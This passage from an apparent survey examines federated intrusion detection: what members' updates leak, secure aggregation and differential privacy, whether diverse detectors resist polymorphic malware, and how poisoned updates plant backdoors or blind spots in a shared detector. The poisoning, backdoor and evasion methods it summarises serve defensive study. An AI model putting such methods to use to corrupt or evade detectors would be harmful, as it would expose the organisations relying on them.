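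The leak tests used batches of one, five or ten records. When Chen and colleagues measured how well their detector worked, each member trained on batches of 1,000. The tests therefore don't show that the attack would have worked on updates from a normally trained detector. The newer attacks on batches of hundreds or thousands make it more likely that it would have, but those experiments used data on incomes and house prices, phone sensor readings and images.

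*PROTEAN*'s prototypes, the averaged descriptions that members exchange for each kind of attack, leak less. *PROTEAN* tested an attack by the server, which recovered only the average profile of each kind of traffic at a member. On the industrial data, the attack's squared error was 74, compared with 1,113 for random guesses. The paper concludes that prototypes do not reveal sensitive details. But if a member has only one record of an attack, the average is that record, so averaging gives the least protection to records of the rarest attacks.

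### Inferring membership and properties

A model usually fits the records it trained on slightly better than other records of the same kind. In 2017, Reza Shokri and colleagues used this difference to infer whether a given record was in a model's training data. They trained imitation models on data they knew, learned how the output for training records differs from the output for other records, and applied the same test to the target model. The attack also works on a finished federated model, and *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that attackers can carry it out during training too. A match in a single member's update identifies which member had the record, which a match in the finished detector does not.

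It is unclear how well membership inference works on network logs. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, lists attacks on data such as people's locations and brain scans, where each record is distinctive. Network logs are full of nearly identical connections, so an attacker learns little from matching one of them. An intruder's own traffic may be more distinctive, and the intruder has an exact copy to test against the model.

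Luca Melis and colleagues showed in 2019 that one participant in joint training could use property inference to tell when a particular person first appeared in another participant's photos, even though the model was being trained for a different task. The equivalent for a hospital would be another participant learning the week in which traces of a breach first appear in its data. The campaign-detection experiment by Röder and colleagues comes close to this on network traffic, because their server could group members by botnet campaign using only ordinary updates.

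### Adding up updates without reading them

The server needs only the sum of the members' updates, so secure aggregation hides the individual updates by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the sum. In the previous section, the three members' updates to one weight were −0.3, −0.1 and +0.9. Multiplied by their shares of the records, these become −0.18, −0.03 and +0.09.

Each pair of members secretly agrees on a mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. The first and second agree on 4.10, the first and third on −2.50, and the second and third on 1.30.

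| Member | Weighted update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.18 | +4.10 − 2.50 | 1.42 |
| Second | −0.03 | −4.10 + 1.30 | −2.83 |
| Third | +0.09 | +2.50 − 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Sum | −0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |

The server gets the correct total but learns nothing else about the three updates. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like a clock, so that every masked value is equally likely. If the third member loses its connection after agreeing on masks, the remaining masks no longer cancel and the sum is useless. Rahmati and Rahmati (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, describe the standard protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, which handles this through secret sharing. Members hold pieces of each other's secrets, and enough of them can rebuild the missing masks. Rahmati and Rahmati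 also point out that a quantum computer could break the key exchange behind these masks, and propose a replacement that should resist one.

In small groups, the sum can reveal individual members' updates. Any member can subtract its own update from the total, so in a group of two, such as the pair of banks in the first Aikya trial, each would learn the other's update exactly. In a group of three, two members who collude can work out the third's update.

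A dishonest server can also get around the masks. *ARES* (2026) describes an attack called LOKI, in which the server sends each member a differently altered model so that each member's contribution ends up in a different part of the sum. The attack works only if all the inputs are zero or above, as they are when members scale their fields from 0 to 1. Members can defend against it by comparing hashes of the models they receive.

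Homomorphic encryption reaches the same sum by another route. In the Paillier scheme, which the detector of long-running intrusions uses, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum:

E(a) × E(b) = E(a + b)

The server can therefore combine encryptions of −18, −3 and 9 (the updates in hundredths) into an encryption of −12 without being able to read any of the four numbers. It can also multiply an encrypted number by a known one, which is enough to compute a weighted average. Paillier alone does not let it compare two updates or pick out the largest. Someone must hold the key that decrypts the total. If every member has a copy and one of them works with the server, the two can decrypt everyone's updates, so some systems split the key and require several members to decrypt together.

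Both methods protect the updates until they are summed, but do not limit what the sum or the resulting detector reveals. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation alone does not stop membership inference, which is why designers usually combine it with differential privacy.

### Limiting what the result can reveal

Differential privacy requires that the result be almost equally likely whether or not one contribution was included. Formally, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one contribution, and any set S of possible results:

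P(result from D₁ is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D₂ is in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the bound fails. A contribution can be one record or everything one member sends. The second column below shows the largest factor by which the result can multiply the odds that a given contribution was included. The third shows how sure an observer who began at 50% could become that it was included, ignoring δ.

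| ε | Odds multiplied by at most | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 1.66 | 5.3 | 84% |
| 5.34 | 208 | 99.5% |
| 30.1 | about 12 trillion | almost 100% |

To protect a whole member, the system first limits how far that member can move the detector, then hides the movement in noise:

1. Clipping. The member measures the length of its update, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If it exceeds a limit C, the member shrinks the whole update to length C.
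2. Noise. The member adds a separate random number to each weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C.
3. Accounting. The system calculates ε from σ and the number of rounds. More noise lowers it and more rounds raise it.

With so few members, the noise can be larger than the average update. Suppose five members train a detector with 12 weights, C is 1 and σ is 3. Averaging reduces the noise on each weight from 3 to 1.34. Over all 12 weights, the noise then has a typical length of 4.6, while the average update can't be longer than 1. With 1,000 phones instead of five organisations, the noise would have a typical length of 0.33. If members also use secure aggregation, each can add less noise, because only the total noise has to be large enough to hide a member's update.

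Camalan and Celiktas measured the trade-off in *A Deployment-Oriented Privacy-Preserving CTI Framework*, using five simulated members and a simple detector of malicious entries in threat feeds. The table shows results after one round of training.

| Data | ε | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | No noise | 100% | 72% |
| Synthetic | 5.34 | 10% | 62% |
| Synthetic | 2.54 | 82% | 77% |
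| Synthetic | 1.66 | 62% | 44% |
| Real malicious-address feed | No noise | 91% | 82% |
| Real malicious-address feed | 1.66 | 81% | 62% |

These figures don't reliably show how much the noise harms detection. About 70% of the synthetic entries were malicious, and the detector without noise seems to have flagged everything. At ε = 1.66, a detection rate of 62% would mean about 43 true alarms per 100 entries. If only 44% of all alarms were true, there would also be about 55 false alarms, but only about 30 of the 100 entries were harmless. The figures for the real feed have the same problem. For one round with σ at 2, the paper also gives an F1 score of 0.795 and an ε of 2.54 in one place, but 0.289 and 2.17 in another. Camalan and Celiktas attribute the poor result at ε = 5.34 to clipping, which shortened every update from a typical length of 2.41 to 1.

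Chen and colleagues also tested noise, which lowered their detectors' accuracy by 0.1 to 4.1 percentage points. But the server still recovered at least 99% of the labels from an untrained detector. In *PROTEAN*, adding noise to the prototypes barely changed the F1 score, and the profiles the server recovered were still far better than guesses.

In *FedDef*, each member replaces its records with artificial ones that look as different as possible but produce almost the same update. Accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points at the main setting, and the recovered traffic no longer passed Kitsune. Labels were harder to hide when there were only two, attack and harmless. In one dataset, the server still recovered 97% of the labels early in training.

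### Why rare attacks suffer most

If only one member has seen an attack, the others can learn about it only from that member's update. Member-level differential privacy requires the shared detector to be almost the same with or without that member. A strict privacy limit (a small ε) therefore rules out much of the benefit of sharing the update, however good the algorithm is.

Suppose ten members train together with C and σ both set to 1, and recognising an attack depends on raising one weight. If all ten have seen the attack and each raises the weight by 0.5, the average rises by 0.5, and the noise on the average is about 0.32. If only one has seen it and the rest leave the weight unchanged, the average rises by 0.05, about a sixth of the noise.

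More rounds help, because the increases add up while the noise partly cancels out. The total increase would match the noise after about 40 rounds. But every round weakens privacy. In the experiments by Camalan and Celiktas, going from one round to 20 with σ at 1 raised ε from 4.7 to 30.1, which gives hardly any protection.

Clipping adds to the problem because it shrinks large updates, and a member with unusual data tends to send a larger one. With a limit of 0.3, the updates of −0.3 and −0.1 in the earlier example would not change, but the third member's +0.9 would shrink to +0.3.

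Protecting single records reduces the shared model's usefulness less than protecting whole members does. A hospital with 5,000 connections from one campaign can help the other members recognise the campaign while hiding whether any one connection was among them. This suits a hospital that mainly wants to protect patients and staff, but it does not hide that the hospital was attacked.

### What still leaks when the defences are combined

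Camalan and Celiktas combined several of these methods in one prototype. An analyst first looks up suspicious addresses in a database of two million synthetic entries through private information retrieval, using the two-server method described earlier. Each member merges the answers with its own logs and trains a detector. The member then clips its update, adds noise and sends it for secure aggregation, which the prototype simulates without the cryptography. A batch of four lookups takes about 40 seconds and 16 MB.

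Private retrieval hides which entry a member wants, but a burst of requests overnight still suggests an incident. The prototype therefore makes every batch the same size and sends batches at fixed intervals. A program trained to distinguish two lookups by their size and timing did no better than chance. To hide an incident as well, a member would have to keep sending batches even when it has nothing to look up, which would come to about 23 GB a day at one batch a minute.

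The finished detector goes to every member, and any of them can test records against it or study what it fails to flag. The prototype's formal guarantee covers only its simpler detector, a logistic regression. The other, a random forest, has some noise added to its outputs but no stated ε.

Taking part can also reveal information. Differential privacy can hide a hospital's participation from someone who sees only the detector, but the server's operator can see the hospital connect. If members join a round only when they have a new attack to report, the operator can infer from a connection that a member has seen one. Members can avoid this by taking part in every round, even when they have nothing new to report.

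Camalan and Celiktas assume that members are honest, and these defences make dishonest members harder to catch. In the example with three masks, the third member could send +9 instead of +0.09. The server would get a sum of 8.79, which would show that something was wrong but not who had caused it. A subtler change would go unnoticed. Clipping would limit the damage, but each member clips its own update before masking it, so a dishonest member can skip that step.

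## The argument that many independent detectors resist polymorphic attacks

A polymorphic attack can reach each hospital in a group as a different variant. Two arguments suggest that the hospitals are still safer together than alone. According to the diversity argument, detectors trained separately make different mistakes, so if a variant evades one detector, another will catch it. According to the speed argument, the group learns from the first victim and shares what it learned before the attacker reaches the rest. These benefits are hard to combine because what one detector learns is easiest to share with identical detectors, which would make the same mistakes.

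Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, envisage many AI systems that each keep learning and share what they learn. One system would observe a new threat, work out a defence and send it to the others, and the collective "becomes rapidly immune to that particular attack". The article reviews research directions and reports no experiment that tests this claim. The claim also leaves open whether the defence would work if the next victim received a different variant.

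### Detectors modelled on the immune system

The diversity argument has an early model in biology. People differ in which protein fragments their cells display to the immune system, so an infection that escapes notice in one person may not in another. Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* (1999), applied this idea to a network of 50 computers. Their system, LISYS, turns each connection into a string of 49 bits that encodes the two addresses and the type of service. Each computer has 100 detectors, which LISYS creates as follows:

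1. It generates a random 49-bit string.
2. For four days, it compares the string with the connections on the network. Two strings match if they have the same 12 consecutive bits in the same positions. If the string matches any connection, LISYS discards it and generates another.
3. A string that survives becomes a working detector. It raises an alarm after about ten matches, and a human operator has a day to confirm the attack.
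4. LISYS replaces each working detector after 14 days on average, unless the detector has proved useful and become a long-lived "memory" detector.

Some attacks fall into what Hofmeyr and Forrest call holes. These attacks look so much like normal traffic that any detector able to match them would also match something normal, and LISYS discards such detectors. Adding more detectors of the same kind does not help detect them.

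In their solution, each computer puts the bits in a different order before comparing them. For example, 01101011 and 00010011 match if the rule requires three consecutive matching bits, because both end in 011. If a computer takes the bits in the order 1, 6, 2, 5, 8, 3, 7, 4, the strings become 00111110 and 00001011, which no longer match. That computer can now have a detector for one string even if the other is normal traffic. Each order has its own holes, so one computer may be able to detect a connection that another cannot. In tests with attacks that resembled normal traffic, this improved detection by a factor of up to three.

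In simulations based on real traffic, LISYS detected all seven recorded incidents and raised 1.76 false alarms a day, or about 0.007% of 25,000 connections. The test conditions were favourable because Hofmeyr and Forrest left out traffic to web and file servers, which had no stable pattern, and drew all the normal traffic from a fixed set of 3,900 connections, so normal behaviour never changed.

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, the Columbia researchers who proposed exchanging abnormal models, make a similar argument about organisations in *Online Training and Sanitization of AD Systems*. They point out that an attacker who wants to fool every member has to imitate normal traffic at each site separately. This is plausible, since the web servers that Boggs and colleagues compared had very little normal traffic in common. But an attacker who wants to break into one hospital only has to imitate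 that hospital's traffic.

### The numbers for five detectors

The diversity argument depends on four assumptions:

- The detectors make their mistakes independently.
- Every variant reaches several detectors.
- The analysts can cope with the extra false alarms.
- The attacker gets only a few tries.

Suppose five detectors each miss 30% of variants and flag 1% of harmless events, and their mistakes are independent. If any one detector can raise an alarm, the group misses only 0.24% of variants (0.3^5), but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4.9% (1 − 0.99^5). Requiring several detectors to agree reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

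| Rule for raising an alarm | Variants missed | False alarms per million harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| One detector on its own | 30% | 10,000 |
| Any one of five | 0.24% | about 49,000 |
| At least two of five | 3.1% | about 980 |
| At least three of five (a majority) | 16% | about 10 |
| At least four of five | 47% | fewer than 1 |

Requiring two detectors to agree produces about a tenth as many misses and false alarms here as using a single detector. A majority vote almost eliminates false alarms but still misses one variant in six.

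The group misses far more variants if its detectors share a blind spot. Suppose 10% of variants get past all five detectors, and each detector still misses 30% overall. Each then misses about 22% of the other variants. Even if one detector's alarm is enough, the group misses 10% + 90% × 0.22^5, or about 10.05%, which is about 40 times the rate with independent mistakes. Adding more detectors with the same blind spot cannot bring the rate below 10%.

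### How often real detectors fail together

The closest thing to a direct test comes from antivirus software. In *CloudAV* (2008), Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian built a service that checks each new file with ten commercial and free antivirus engines and two programs that observe what the file does. They tested the antivirus engines on 7,220 malware samples collected over a year. The table covers samples from the last week of collection, when there had been the least time to update the engines to detect them. The last column gives the product of the engines' individual miss rates, averaged over all combinations of the same number of engines.

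| Number of engines | Samples missed | Samples missed if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.006% |

Ten engines together missed about a seventh as many samples as the average single engine. But they missed roughly 1,000 times as many as ten independent engines would have, and only slightly fewer than three independent engines would have. The best combination of three engines detected 93.6% of the samples, almost as many as all ten, while the worst detected 69.1%.

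Later research on 32 antivirus products also supports combining them. In *Diversity for Security* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues used 1,599 samples collected over 178 days and concluded that diverse products could bring significant gains. In a related paper, *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, they note that security advice commonly recommends diversity, but evidence of whether it works is rare.

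Engines fail together partly because some share the same underlying technology. *MalDICT* (2023) found 11 products in its data that used BitDefender's engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. Companies also buy each other, and some products appear to copy other products' verdicts. Suppose three of the five detectors in the earlier example use the same engine. A majority vote then always follows that engine, so the group misses 30% of variants and raises 10,000 false alarms per million harmless events, just as a single detector would. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports on Phishing* (2022) notes that votes on web addresses can be biased in the same way. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that sorts malware into families, reduces the problem by counting related products as one vote when they give the same answer.

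Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022), in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, analysed 25 million VirusTotal reports covering ten years and 93 engines. Their analysis suggests that direct links between engines, such as copying and licensing, explain less of the similarity in their verdicts than researchers had thought. The relationships between engines also changed a great deal over time, so a list of related products can go out of date. The paper also cites an earlier experiment that rescanned 14,000 samples every day for over a year and found five groups of engines whose verdicts changed at similar times.

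Joyce and colleagues measured how often engines agree, not how often they make the same mistake. Two independent engines that each detect 70% of malware will agree on 58% of it, since both detect 49% and both miss 9%. *CloudAV*'s figures are therefore better evidence than agreement rates that engines miss the same malware.

Detectors can also fail together without any link between them, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose each of five detectors misses 10% of easy variants and 50% of hard ones, and half of all variants are hard. Each detector still misses 30% overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, about 1.6% of variants evade all five, over six times the 0.24% in the first example.

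*CloudAV* borrows its approach from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that a fault in one version does not make the whole system fail. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 such versions in 1986 and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separately trained anomaly models may be more varied than antivirus engines because they learn from different sites, but models that use the same detection program and features will probably share many weaknesses.

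### False alarms when detectors vote

Correlation between detectors also reduces the downside of requiring them to agree. Oberheide and colleagues collected 12 harmless files that at least one engine had flagged, including printer drivers and password recovery tools, and tried four voting rules.

| Engines that must agree | Malware missed, full year | Harmless files still flagged, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
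| 1 | 2.3% | 12 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 5 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 2 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 0 |

Requiring four engines to agree removed every false alarm and reduced detection by less than four percentage points, whereas requiring four detectors to agree in the five-detector example missed nearly half of all variants. The reduction was small for the engines because most of them recognised the same older malware. It would probably be larger for new variants, which fewer engines recognise. Twelve files are also too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

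Files are also easier to check than network events, because many computers run the same programs. In one university computer lab, users started programs 20,500 times a day, but only 217 different ones. At a false-positive rate of 4.9%, checking each of these once would produce about 11 false alarms a day. At the same rate, a network monitor that examines a million harmless events a day would produce about 49,000. A rule that lets any one detector raise an alarm may therefore suit a file scanner but overwhelm a team that monitors traffic.

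### Whether a variant reaches more than one detector

LISYS benefited from running on a network where every computer could see every connection. Hofmeyr and Forrest warned that it would lose many of its advantages on a switched network, where each computer receives only its own traffic. A sharing group resembles a switched network because each member sees only its own traffic. If an attacker sends a variant to one hospital, only that hospital's detector examines it, however many different detectors the other members have.

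Sharing alerts, as in the system by Boggs and colleagues, does not solve this problem. If the hospital's own detector accepts a variant, the other sites never get to check it. To benefit from their detectors, the hospital would have to either send the other sites all its traffic, which would no longer keep its data private, or run copies of their detectors itself.

Running copies of other hospitals' models works better for models of abnormal traffic than for models of normal traffic, because a model of another hospital's normal traffic would probably flag much of the local hospital's harmless traffic. The most useful detectors to import are those that detect different attacks but classify the same local traffic as harmless.

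### How many tries the attacker gets

The 0.24% miss rate applies to a single variant, and a polymorphic engine can easily make thousands. If each variant has an independent chance q of getting past all the detectors, the chance that at least one of N variants succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 0.24% and the attacker tries 1,000 variants, the chance that at least one evades every detector is about 91%. The chance passes 50% at 285 variants, and the attacker needs 412 tries on average. Ten independent detectors would raise that average to about 169,000 tries, which is still feasible for a program that makes and tests variants automatically.

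The attacker's main difficulty is testing variants without being noticed. If the attacker sends them to a hospital one at a time, the detectors will raise alarms on an average of 411 before one gets through, which gives the hospital plenty of warning. An attacker with copies of the detectors can test them all in private. Criminals also pay for scanning services that check malware against many antivirus products without passing samples to the vendors. Dutch and American authorities took one of the best known, AVCheck, offline in May 2025.

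An attacker may not need an exact copy of a detector. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Ian Goodfellow showed that inputs designed to fool one machine-learning model often fool another, even one of a different type. They used 800 queries to train imitations of models hosted by Amazon and Google, then altered images of handwritten digits to fool the imitations. The altered images also fooled Amazon's model 96% of the time and Google's 89%. Malware is harder to alter than an image because it has to keep working, but an attacker who has tuned a variant against one detector should still expect a better than 30% chance of evading a second that learned from similar data.

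Attackers can also target several detectors at once. In 2017, Warren He and colleagues combined three methods for spotting manipulated images, which other researchers had designed separately, and showed that an attacker who knew about all three could fool the combination with changes that were still small. In a 2019 contest at the DEF CON security conference, contestants had to alter 50 malicious Windows programs so that they still worked but got past three machine-learning detectors. The winner got all 50 past all three. However, the contestants had access to the detectors, and two of the three had the same basic design, so the result is weak evidence of how an attacker would do against an unfamiliar and more varied group.

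Changing the detectors regularly makes an attacker's private testing less reliable. Hofmeyr and Forrest replaced theirs partly because an attacker who found a permanent gap could keep using it. With an average life of 14 days, only about 37% of a computer's ordinary detectors would remain two weeks after an attacker copied them. But at any given time, about 23% of all detectors were in their trial period and could not raise an alarm.

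### What a common detector gives up

Federated averaging helps members share what they learn, but it removes the diversity between them because they all use the same detector. Soltoggio and colleagues note that most federated learning produces a single central model.

Suppose an attacker sends the same variant to five hospitals. The table compares five independent detectors, one at each hospital, with a single detector used by all five. Every detector misses 30% of variants.

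| Outcome | Separate detectors | Common detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals that miss the attack | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance that every hospital detects it | 17% | 70% |
| Chance that every hospital misses it | 0.24% | 30% |
| Chance that at least one raises an alarm | 99.76% | 70% |

The average is the same because each hospital's own detector still misses 30% of attacks. But separate detectors make it almost certain that at least one hospital will detect the attack and be able to warn the others. With a common detector, there is a 30% chance that all five miss it.

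The comparison is a little unfair to the common detector, because learning from every member's data should reduce its miss rate. If it missed only 10% of variants, an average of 0.5 hospitals would miss the attack, a third as many as with separate detectors. But the chance that all five miss it would be 10%, about 40 times as high as with separate detectors. A group may therefore prefer the common detector if it mainly wants fewer breaches, but it has reason to keep separate ones if it fears a single attack that breaches all its members at once.

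The advantage of separate detectors shrinks if the attacker sends a different variant to each hospital, because a common detector may then catch one variant and miss another. But every member has a copy of the common detector, so an attacker who steals a copy can test variants in private until one gets through, then use that variant against every member. If the detector misses 30% of variants, finding one that gets through takes three or four tries on average.

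In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber got most of the malware they tried past Cylance's machine-learning antivirus by adding strings from a popular video game to the files. The model had learned to give a lot of weight to signs that a file was harmless. The same trick could work against any customer that relied on the same model.

### Combining a shared detector with local ones

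A member can keep some diversity by running a private detector alongside the common one. Suppose each misses 30% of variants and flags 1% of harmless events, their mistakes are independent, and either can raise an alarm. Together they miss 9% of variants and flag about 2% of harmless events. If an attacker has a copy of the common detector and tests variants until one passes, the private detector still catches 70% of them. This only works if the member keeps the private detector secret. A model of the site's normal traffic suits this role because it is specific to the site and members already have good reason not to share it.

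Detectors are less independent when they are personalised versions of a common one. *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (Pasdar, Kasra Kermanshahi and colleagues, 2026) describes ZAID, a system for military networks in which each group of vehicles or command posts forms a "zone". All zones use the same neural network, most of which stays fixed. Each zone adds small trainable parts, called adapters, to fit the network to its own traffic. The system also uses an autoencoder, trained on normal traffic, as a second check on whether an event is unusual. The zones periodically combine small sets of trained values through federated learning.

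To test ZAID on unfamiliar attacks, the researchers left three types out of the labelled training data and introduced them when the zones started using and adapting the system. ZAID's best accuracy on the new attacks was 83.16%, and 71.64% on a second dataset. The results are encouraging, but they do not measure how much diversity helped. The zones could adapt as they encountered the new attacks, and nobody altered an attack in response to the detector. Because the zones share most of their network, a variant that exploits a weakness in the fixed part may get past all of them.

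Jamshidi, Abdul-Wahab and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-LLM Cooperative Federated Zero-Shot Intrusion Detection*, use diversity in another way. Three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B) each turn written descriptions of attacks into lists of numbers. Members then use federated learning to train a common model that converts network traffic into the same kind of list, so that the system can find the attack description closest to an event. The event's risk of being a new kind of attack is:

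λ × D + (1 − λ) × (1 − similarity)

Here D is how much the three language models disagree about the closest attack description, similarity is how well the event matches that description, and λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is 0.5 and D is 0.2, an event with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.15, and one with a similarity of 0.4 scores 0.40.

Jamshidi and colleagues report over 80% accuracy on attack patterns missing from the training data, and that their method distinguishes new attacks more than 10% better than one that uses similarity alone. However, their system is closer to one shared detector than to three independent ones. The language models differ over the description of an attack, not over the traffic itself, and every member uses the same model to convert traffic. An attacker who finds a variant that this model mistakes for harmless activity can therefore use it against every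 member.

Members could get more diversity by using different features, much as each computer in LISYS put the bits in a different order. One hospital might model web requests, another logins and a third the activity of programs on its machines. An attacker would find it harder to disguise all of these at once than to evade three models of the same bytes. But members could not average such models, because each kind uses different fields. Each hospital would have to run all three kinds of detector and combine their results by vote, and the group could then train one common model of each kind.

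This difficulty applies to sharing learned knowledge in general. Soltoggio and colleagues point out that model parameters usually work only in models of the same design, while almost any model can learn from shared examples. Examples take up more space than parameters and reveal more about the member that sends them. The more varied the members' detectors are, the more the group must rely on examples or threat indicators, which reduce privacy and cause delays.

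### Whether a lesson carries over to the next variant

For the speed argument to work, a lesson has to arrive before the attacker and still apply when the attack changes. Suppose an attacker plans to attack 100 members, each with a new variant, and nobody can stop the attack without the lesson. If the lesson arrives after k members have been hit and stops each later variant with probability c, the expected number of victims is:

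k + (100 − k) × (1 − c)

| Members hit before the lesson arrives | Lesson stops every later variant | Lesson stops half | Lesson stops none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

Sharing a lesson quickly helps most when the lesson also stops later variants, and makes no difference if it stops none. If it stops every later variant, sharing it after one victim instead of ten saves nine members. If it stops half, the same speed saves four or five, and improving the lesson would help more than sharing it sooner.

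*CloudAV* describes a service that checks a file once and stores the verdict for the whole network, so any other computer that opens the same file gets an answer almost immediately. But the service identifies files by their hashes, so a stored verdict does not apply to a new variant, which the antivirus engines must check from scratch. Oberheide and colleagues suggest using a fingerprint that stays similar when a file changes slightly, but they did not test one. Such a fingerprint would help little against malware that encrypts its whole body with a new key for each variant.

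LISYS provides some evidence of learning, but only for repeated attacks. Hofmeyr and Forrest gave it 1,000 random strings that represented unusual connections, and it detected 25% of them. When they repeated the strings 20 days later, it detected 75%, because some detectors had become memory detectors, which raise an alarm after one match instead of ten. The test did not include variants, which a memory detector would recognise only if they kept 12 matching bits in the right place. Hofmeyr and Forrest also planned for memory detectors to copy themselves to neighbouring computers, a small-scale version of the speed argument, but had not built this part.

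Experiments on variants have had mixed results. The shared detector that Ongun and colleagues tested performed fairly well against a new domain and address, but badly against malware that was new to every member. The shellcode variants in *Casting out Demons* had few byte sequences in common, so learning to detect one would have helped little in detecting the next.

The outcome therefore depends on what the lesson describes. A hash covers a single variant, while a domain name, a vulnerability signature or a description of behaviour can cover many. A group that expects polymorphic attacks gains most by sharing these broader lessons, even if they take longer to prepare than a hash.

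Developing a detection update can also take much longer than sending it. Oberheide and colleagues tested a year's worth of weekly updates to McAfee's antivirus software. The samples that it eventually recognised were detected an average of about 48 days after they first appeared. Katti and colleagues often observed attackers reaching the next network within ten minutes. An update that takes 48 days is no help against such attackers, but it can still help against a longer campaign.

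Soltoggio and colleagues recommend that members test what they receive before using it, because an automatic system would spread a false lesson as quickly as a true one. Testing takes time, but the table suggests that a short delay may add few victims when a lesson only partly carries over to later variants. If the lesson stops half of those variants and testing lets the attacker reach ten members instead of one, the group has 55 victims instead of 50.5.

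## Poisoned updates, and the rules meant to contain them

Every member of a federated system adopts the averaged detector, so one false update reaches all of them in the next round. Plain averaging doesn't limit how much a single member can change a weight. A member can also gain influence by overstating how many records it trained on. If the smallest member in the earlier example claimed 9,000 records instead of 100, its share of the average would rise from 10% to 91%.

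### Who might poison a detector

| Adversary | What it controls |
|---|---|
| A dishonest member | Its own data, its training and the update it sends |
| An intruder inside an honest member | Whatever the intruder can reach, perhaps only the labels on stored traffic |
| An outsider who sends traffic to members | A small part of what those members learn from |
| The server's operator | The detector that every member receives |

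An attacker's level of access matters more than its motive. An attacker who controls a member's training program can send any numbers as an update, while one who can only change the member's data is limited to what the normal training program produces from it. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) grades attackers by access, from those who can only alter data, to those who can also alter the training, to those who can also use information from the server. It also notes that a malicious member may be a fake that the attacker created in order to join.

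The experiments with exchanged abnormal models showed that an outsider's traffic can corrupt one site's normal model. In federated learning, updates from honest members dilute this poisoning, but what remains reaches every member.

### What the poisoner wants

Some attackers want to reduce the detector's overall accuracy. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this can go unnoticed for a long time. If poisoning keeps a model at 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%, its owners may conclude that 80% is the best it can do.

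An attacker who plans to break into members' systems has the narrower aim of getting one particular attack past the detector. The poisoned detector may misclassify that attack wherever it appears, or it may contain a backdoor that lets malicious traffic through only if it carries a mark the attacker chose. In both cases, the detector works normally on all other traffic.

Such an attack barely changes a detector's overall accuracy. If ten of a network's million daily events are attacks, a detector that misses all ten is only 0.001 percentage points less accurate than one that catches them all.

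The attacker can also try to cause false alarms. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% on the same network would add about 9,000 alarms a day. Analysts would probably switch the detector off, which would help the attacker as much as a backdoor.

### Damage when nobody defends the detector

Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, trained one detector for spam text messages and another for Android malware. One set of tests simulated 20 organisations, and the dishonest ones reversed all their labels, swapping "malicious" and "harmless". The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the shared detector lost under plain averaging.

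| Bad organisations | Spam detector | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 of 20 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 of 20 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| 6 of 20 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| 8 of 20 | 50.2 | 3.6 |

One bad organisation made no real difference, and two did little harm on average. But the spam results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points when four organisations were bad. Bi and colleagues tested only general damage and left attacks on chosen targets for later work, so these figures are weak evidence about an attacker who wants to hide a single attack.

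Ongun and colleagues tested that aim with *CELEST*, again dividing the two universities' networks into 30 members. Training lasted 48 half-hour rounds, and the poisoning started in the 20th. Some honest members, called helpers, already had correctly labelled examples of the traffic the attacker wanted to hide.

A single bad member that exaggerated its updates substantially damaged detection when there was one helper, but the attacker needed five such members when there were five helpers. The detector's score, on the scale where 1 is perfect, fell to 0.11 within five hours with one helper and within three hours with five. Reversing labels without exaggerating the updates did less harm.

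The number of helpers matters a lot for new attacks. When an attack first appears, only one member may have examples of it, so the shared detector is easiest to poison just when members most need to learn from each other.

Other studies of network traffic have had mixed results. *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel, 2025) found that the effect of reversed labels ranges from slight to severe, depending on the training settings and the data. In *Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, 2025), the server easily detected reversed labels, but changes to the recorded features of the traffic were much harder to detect.

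Combining models by vote can also limit the damage. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), three members each trained 100 decision trees, and all 300 trees voted. When one member reversed up to 60% of its labels, the accuracy of its own trees fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the shared detector's accuracy never fell below 99.94% because the other members' 200 trees outvoted them. Muallem and colleagues suggest that a server could identify a bad member by testing each member's model on shared data and looking for such a drop.

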